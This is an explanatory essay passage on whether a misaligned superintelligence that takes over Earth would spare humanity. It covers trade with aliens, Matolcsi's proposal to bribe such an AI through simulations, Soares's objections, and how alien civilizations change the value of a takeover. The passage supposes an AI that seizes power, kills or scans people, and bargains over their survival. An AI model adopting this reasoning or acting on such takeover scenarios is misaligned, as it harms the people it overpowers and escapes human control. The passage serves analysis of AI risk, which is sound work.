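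This leaves open whether an AI would have any such concern. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AI would be at least somewhat nice, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. Still, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most ways an AI could have slightly human-like preferences would not give humanity even a slightly nice future.

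Even an AI that did not care about people could have a reason to spare them if it might later sell them to aliens. Suppose that storing everyone as uploads takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that an interested neighbor would give it the equivalent of a billionth in exchange. Storing them is then worthwhile if the chance of finding such a neighbor is above one in a thousand. If SIA is right, a long-lived, expanding singleton is almost certain to meet others, so the AI needs only a one in a thousand chance that any of them wants humans. Under Cook's middle version of SSA, the chance of a meeting is at most 15%, so it needs at least a one in 150 chance. Soares accepts that an AI might store human minds and that friendly aliens might later buy them, but thinks this would depend on the aliens' compassion and would not make the takeover less of a disaster.

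The argument gives an AI a much stronger reason to preserve records of people than to keep them alive. If aliens would pay as much for a brain scan as for a living person, the AI could scan everyone, kill them and still make the sale. People might be safe for a while if the AI could not scan brains early on. After that, their safety would depend on buyers paying more for people who had been left to live in peace. Buyers would also struggle to check whether the minds they were offered were real, since a superintelligence could invent convincing human minds that had never existed.

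The AI would also have to be extremely patient. If it valued each year one millionth less than the year before, a benefit 200 million years away would be worth about 10⁻⁸⁷ as much to it as the same benefit today. But an AI that impatient would care less about most of what it could gain by taking over.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes strengthening the incentive by broadcasting a message into space. In it, humanity would ask aliens to favor AIs that had treated their makers well, and promise to do the same. The message might take hundreds of millions of years to reach an expanding civilization, but it would immediately join the text that AI developers use for training, where a future superintelligence could find it. It is unclear how seriously such an AI would take a promise from people it had just overpowered.

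### Payment from a civilization that succeeded

A reward for sparing people could also come from somewhere the AI will never visit. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines a humanity that has solved alignment and settled a large part of the universe. It runs many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build superintelligence. If an AI takes over one of these societies and spares its people, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the people, or stops to test whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

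An AI that takes over the real Earth then has to consider whether it is in a simulation and being watched. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. Let p be the chance that the world is simulated. An AI that only wants as many planets as possible does better on average by sparing humanity when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

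Matolcsi wants the AI to change its own code so that it can never harm people, and to do so before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. It could then conquer the rest of the universe while people lived freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would intervene only to stop them from wiping themselves out, for example by building another dangerous AI.

Matolcsi would offer less for worse treatment. An AI that killed most people but left some of the population free would get two planets, and so would one that killed everyone but kept running them as uploads, provided the copies were conscious. These are one person's offers, and an AI could only guess what terms the real simulators had in mind.

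One of several objections Soares has raised is that humanity's success may be far too unlikely for the survivors to offer much in exchange. Soares thinks in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If humanity were 75 coin tosses away from success, it would succeed in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The affectable universe contains roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, so even if the survivors gave away all of them, there would be only about a twentieth of a star for each branch where humanity had failed.

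The result is very different if success is merely unlikely. Suppose the survivors held the whole affectable universe and gave away a billionth of it, or about two trillion stars. They could offer one star for each branch where humanity failed, as long as it succeeded in more than one branch in two trillion. Matolcsi thinks the chance is far better than Soares's example implies, and adds that one could count branches from 200 years ago, when more possible histories were still open, instead of from now.

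Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what a particular AI wanted, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that they would observe the AI in the simulation and give it planets to use as it liked. Finally, Soares objects that the survivors might prefer to use the planets for themselves. A total utilitarian would agree, since the plan gives up several planets in one world to save one in another. But Matolcsi thinks many people would gladly give up planets to save families like their own, and only a small minority would need to.

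Aliens could also offer the singleton resources to keep humans alive. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, some powerful beings very likely care about outcomes like human survival, and it might be enough for a few of them to spend a small part of their wealth on it. Soares replies that species able to handle AI safely have better uses for their resources than insuring species that cannot.

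The plan only offers rewards, which avoids a serious problem with threats. Matolcsi rejects, on moral grounds, torturing simulated AIs to make them obey, and accepts that a clever AI might ignore such threats anyway. The plan's weakest point is timing, because the AI has to make a permanent commitment while it is still unsure what kind of world it lives in. If it strongly suspected that its world was real, it would gain by waiting to find out. It also has to care about what happens outside its own world. Nobody knows whether a real misaligned AI would meet either condition.

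### The value of what aliens hold

If aliens used the rest of the universe, a misaligned singleton from Earth could waste only its own share. That share is about 0.1% of the space it could reach in one of the universes Cook describes and 31% in the other. How the rest turned out would depend on the aliens.

Aliens also change how an AI takeover compares with other disasters. Suppose Earth's share of space is worth 100 if people use it well, 50 if aliens use it and 5 if a misaligned AI does. MacAskill guessed that if a plague killed everyone and left no AI behind, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling that space. The expected value after the plague would then be 25. An AI that killed everyone and expanded would leave only 5, because it would keep the aliens out.

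But the 50 for aliens is only a guess, since we have no other civilization to compare ourselves with. Wiblin says it is good for humanity to take the galaxy only if we are better than the typical civilization that might take it later, which depends on our values, wisdom and ability to avoid tyranny. Anyone who thinks humans will probably lose control of AI should expect many aliens to have lost control of theirs. If four in five expanding civilizations were misaligned AIs whose use of the space was worth nothing, and the rest were worth 50, the average would fall to 10. The plague would then leave an expected value of 5, no better than the misaligned AI. A cruel human regime could be worse than either, if the lives it created were bad enough.

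Soares (2022) put the chance of utopia at 100% if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* disputes that certainty. Soares also guessed, at odds of four to one, that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower a humanity that could never build superintelligence. How well the future went would then depend on the victors' values.

If Soares is right, this is a reason not to give up superintelligence forever, but a very weak reason to hurry. Waiting a thousand years would lose about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and no alien power is likely to arrive in that time. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that holding off on superintelligence for the foreseeable future is best both for people alive today and for the long-term future, including that of non-human minds.
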